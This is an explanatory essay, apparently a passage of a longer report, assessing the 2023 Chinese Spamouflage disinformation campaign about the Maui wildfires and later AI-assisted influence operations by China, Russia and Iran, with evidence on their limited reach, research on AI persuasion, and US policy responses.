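A low rating does not necessarily mean that the operators failed. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works better for operations that try to go viral than for those that do not need wide exposure. Clint Watts, who runs the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, told the Times that China was "building capacity" by creating covert accounts that it could use later. If that was the purpose, the number of readers in August 2023 mattered less than whether the accounts survived. The campaign seems to have done poorly on that measure too, since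 five platforms appear to have removed accounts that NewsGuard reported.

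## Did the campaign mark a change in how states use AI for propaganda?

The campaign probably marked only a small change in how states use AI for propaganda. Spamouflage had turned to conspiracy theories about the United States a year before the fires, and it did not gain a large audience in nearly three more years of experimenting with AI. AI has made it cheaper for such networks to produce more content in more forms. Claims that the Maui campaign marked a bigger change date from September 2023, when nobody could know what the network would do next.

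### The case made in 2023

Sanger and Myers called the campaign "a rapid change of tactics". Until then, they wrote, China's influence campaigns had focused on defending its policies on Taiwan and other subjects. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of their article quoted three researchers who thought something new was under way.

Clint Watts of Microsoft compared the campaign to Russia's preparations for the 2016 US presidential election. "This would be Russia in 2015," he said, referring to the bots and fake accounts Russia created before its main operation. The Alliance for Securing Democracy reported Microsoft's suggestion that the network was building an audience and looking for real accounts to engage with later.

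Brian Liston of Recorded Future thought the subject matter was new, because the network was amplifying conspiracy theories "not directly related to some of their interests, like Taiwan". Marcellino and his RAND co-authors warned that AI would allow a "critical jump forward" in influence operations.

### An earlier turn to conspiracy theories

In its study of Empire Dragon, Liston's company, Recorded Future, had already dated the change in subject matter to August 2022. It found that the network had previously concentrated on long-standing targets, such as the exiled businessman Guo Wengui, the Falun Gong religious movement and alleged American hacking. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan that month, the network increasingly reacted to the news with short bursts of identical posts. In September 2022 it promoted a theory from TikTok that Liz Truss, Britain's new prime minister, had caused Queen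 Elizabeth II's death with a "handshake of death".

Two operations in early 2023 resemble the Maui campaign more closely. On 25 January the American activist group Project Veritas published an undercover video of a Pfizer employee and claimed it showed the company was developing new strains of COVID-19. Recorded Future found more than 230 posts from the network exploiting the video. On 8 February the journalist Seymour Hersh accused the United States of blowing up the Nord Stream gas pipelines, and the network followed with more than 350 posts in at least 19 languages.

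In both cases the operators borrowed a claim that was already circulating in the West. In December 2022 they had also spread an invented story that the United States had cast the only vote against a biological weapons agreement, but there was no such agreement.

Sanger and Myers mention in their own article that President Biden had complained to Xi Jinping in late 2022 about China's role in spreading false claims that the US had biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. "Rapid change" therefore overstates what happened in August 2023, when the Maui campaign applied a year-old approach to a natural disaster and added realistic AI-generated pictures.

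Watts's comparison with Russia is harder to assess. The network registered accounts aggressively between July 2022 and February 2023, but its operators do not seem to have been saving many of them for later. Recorded Future found that accounts created in 2021 first posted nearly 400 days after creation on average, while those created since August 2022 first posted within ten. This exaggerates the drop, because new accounts that were still dormant had no first post to measure, but the newer accounts in the sample still seem to have been made for immediate use.

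The network turned to the 2024 US election, as Watts and others had expected. Recorded Future (2024) found that it amplified arguments about racial inequality and campus protests but drew "very little organic engagement" despite having thousands of accounts and other assets. There is no sign that its reach came close to that of a successful national campaign.

The operators had also copied only part of the Russian approach. In its Maui report, Recorded Future (2023) described Russian state-funded media amplifying criticisms of the federal response that Americans were already making. The Chinese network instead invented a statement by MI6, which is much harder to get people to repeat.

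### RAND's warning was about accounts

Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), one of Marcellino's co-authors, told a US government commission that RAND's "critical jump forward" was in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". The Maui campaign barely tried to make its accounts plausible. AI could make fake accounts seem more authentic and let operators run more of them with fewer staff and less risk of detection. For example, a language model could give each account its own voice and have it chat about ordinary life, bringing up politics only occasionally.

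The campaign used AI-generated pictures of Maui, but its posts still came from crude fake accounts that repeated identical text. A platform could find them by searching for one sentence.

In *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (October 2023) discussed the much larger Chinese network that Meta had reported in August. They thought that people still ultimately ran the network and that it had produced "marginal real-world results". They warned about what such a network might do once its operators used AI to run the accounts.

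### From Fukushima to Taiwan

The network's next large campaign began within weeks of the fires. Japan started releasing treated wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant on 24 August 2023, and Storm-1376 attacked the decision in Japanese, Korean, English and other languages. According to Microsoft, some posts accused the United States of poisoning other countries to maintain "water hegemony". Microsoft thought the content bore "the hallmarks of AI generation" but did not explain what they were.

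The network's campaign against Japan's release of Fukushima wastewater was better designed than the one about Maui. Many people in the region were already angry about the release, and the network posted hundreds of times in Korean, including on South Korean sites such as Kakao Story and Tistory. It also amplified Lee Jae-myung, then South Korea's opposition leader, who had called the release "contaminated water terror". Some of its videos were identical to ones uploaded by influencers affiliated with Chinese state media. No one has published evidence of such a close link to official propaganda for the weather-weapon posts.

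The network posted about another disaster after a train carrying molten sulphur derailed in Kentucky in November 2023. About a week after the derailment, its accounts suggested that the US government might have caused the accident and was "deliberately hiding something". Some compared it to cover-up theories about Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft did not report any AI-generated content in this campaign.

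Before Taiwan's election on 13 January 2024, Storm-1376 used several kinds of AI content at once:

- **Audio:** On election day it posted recordings in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seemed to endorse a candidate. Gou had left the race in November and had endorsed nobody. Microsoft judged that his voice was probably AI-generated.
- **Presenters:** AI-generated newsreaders appeared in videos about Taiwanese officials. The operators made them with CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.
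- **Memes:** A daily series counted down to removing the governing party from power and accused its candidate, William Lai, of embezzlement. The captions used the simplified characters of mainland China, which Taiwan does not use.

Microsoft said the Taiwan campaign was the first time it had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. That makes it a better candidate for a turning point than the Maui campaign, at least in its choice of target. But YouTube acted on the Gou recordings before they reached many people, and Lai won. In April 2024 Microsoft concluded that the effect of such content on audiences "remains low", though it thought China's experiments "may prove effective down the line".

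Nick Monaco, an analyst at the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Gingham Typhoon's Cyber Expansion Into the South Pacific* (2024) that the network had spread tens of thousands of messages about Maui within days. But he thought any assumption that scale would make up for poor content had "largely proven untrue", because often only the network's own accounts saw the posts.

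Monaco also gave two details missing from Microsoft's account of the Maui campaign. He said the company had detected the campaign the day after publishing its September 2023 report, which would explain why that report does not mention Maui. He also said analysts had used "in house tooling and other investigative techniques" to establish that the pictures were AI-generated, but he did not describe the tools or how reliable they were.

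### The results by 2026

US intelligence officials took a similar view of AI during the 2024 election campaign. The Washington Times (2024) quoted one who called it "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". Evidence published since then about Chinese operations mostly fits that description.

The best example is the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. That month, the ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit her, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

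OpenAI then looked for the operation's posts and found memes and videos accusing Takaichi of far-right connections, including cartoons on the art site Pixiv that were labelled as AI-generated. By late November, no video on the YouTube channel it examined had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no engagement. OpenAI probably missed some of the campaign, since the user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

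The same user described a much larger effort, in which one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The user had little reason to understate the results.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two more campaigns. In one, accounts posing as Americans blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI thought its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. In the other, accounts criticised US tariffs and technology policy with short comments and cartoons of President Trump. OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the data-centre campaign beyond the operators' own activity, and placed the tariff campaign in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout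 Scale.

OpenAI did not attribute either campaign to Spamouflage. It also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it depends on data centres and some of the accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. But OpenAI stressed how few people noticed the activity, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to do.

A month later, Graphika reported a tactic it had not seen Spamouflage use before. *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) reports that the network used fake accounts on Facebook and X to spread altered flyers and false information about an event organised by Safeguard Defenders and protests by Tibetan and Uyghur groups, all critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Graphika's public summary does not mention AI, and changing the date on a flyer requires only an image editor.

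This tactic may matter more than the AI-generated pictures did. A flyer with the wrong details only has to reach the few dozen people planning to attend, so low engagement would not show that it had failed. Nor would low engagement show that harassment had failed. The ChatGPT user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a dissident, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it found that X had restricted his account.

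### Why persuasive content can go unseen

A few weeks after the Maui campaign became public, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. People who want false stories can already find plenty, so producing more does not mean people will consume more. The researchers also doubted that better quality or more personalisation would make much difference, because realistic fakes were possible before generative AI and a personalised message still has to reach the right person.

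The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments on persuasion. Josh Goldstein and colleagues, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), started with articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write new articles making the same claims. They then surveyed 8,221 Americans:

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
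|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |

GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as the human propagandists, and it did better when a person edited its instructions or selected its best articles. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so these results probably understate what propagandists can now produce.

*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examines a website with ties to Russia that began using AI to produce its articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is good evidence that AI makes propagandists more productive without making their work less convincing.

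But in both experiments the researchers showed people the articles, whereas the Maui operators had to find their own readers. An article that persuades one reader in five will probably persuade at most one person if only four people see it.

OpenAI found that a user in an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request. Six of them later appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was the more likely explanation for the difference, though six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed.

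Spamouflage has repeatedly failed to attract an audience. AI can write a post in Igbo within seconds, but it does not supply people who want to read it. An operator can try to build a following, buy one, or persuade someone popular to share the material. Platforms make the first two harder by removing accounts, and the third requires a story that people want to repeat.

Iran's propaganda during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel shows that AI-generated content can spread widely when its operators have an audience. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) cites an analysis of Iranian diplomatic accounts that posted AI-generated memes mocking American leaders. They received nearly a billion views in 50 days. These were official accounts joking about a war that people around the world were following.

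Covert accounts reached people too. The same report cites a study by the company Cyabra, which found 47 fake accounts whose AI-generated videos of American military funerals and grieving families had more than 40 million views. Even allowing for bots, that figure is too large to dismiss, so the poor results of Chinese operations do not show that covert AI propaganda generally fails.

Recorded Future concluded that AI had accelerated Iran's existing methods without creating new ones. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, reached a similar conclusion about China and Russia, whose networks had used AI to boost existing tactics since at least 2022. She expects China to improve faster than Russia because it can draw on its own advanced AI industry, including to tailor content to individual users.

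### Weather weapons without China

Claims about weather control returned after hurricanes struck the south-eastern United States in autumn 2024. According to PolitiFact, people claimed that someone had engineered the storms and steered them towards Florida. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, also made claims about weather control.

Greene was the kind of prominent supporter that the Maui campaign never found. There is no evidence that she or others got the idea from Spamouflage, and Americans had been blaming disasters on secret technology for years. A foreign network that wants to spread such stories can now amplify American politicians, which is easier than inventing a British intelligence leak.

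### Political responses

The Maui campaign came up in Congress the day after it made the news. At the Senate hearing of 12 September 2023, Senator Hirono asked Brad Smith how to stop foreign governments from targeting disaster victims with AI-generated disinformation. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), she said of such foreign activity, "I didn't know this was happening, by the way," and doubted that people on Maui had known either.

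Smith wanted governments to agree that exploiting disasters in this way was "off limits". Such an agreement would need an accepted way to establish who was responsible for a covert operation, and the public evidence on Maui would not have settled that.

Senators and witnesses also discussed rules for AI companies. John Kennedy of Louisiana described a bill that would require anyone whose AI system produces content for consumers to disclose that AI produced it and who owns the system. This might help with legitimate businesses, but people running fake accounts would have no reason to comply. Smith suggested "Know Your Customer" rules, like those for banks, so that companies would know who was using their systems and could stop abuse.

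The Takaichi case shows the limits of that approach. OpenAI's model refused to plan the campaign, and the company later identified the user and banned the account, but the operation went ahead anyway. The user also described colleagues experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can run on their own computers, where no outside company can refuse requests or watch for suspicious ones.

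The US government has dismantled much of its capacity to track foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the center's successor that April. Rubio and other critics said the government's counter-disinformation work censored Americans, while its defenders warned that the closures would make foreign campaigns harder to detect. The public now depends heavily on companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Graphika for information about Spamouflage, and those companies decide for themselves what evidence to release.
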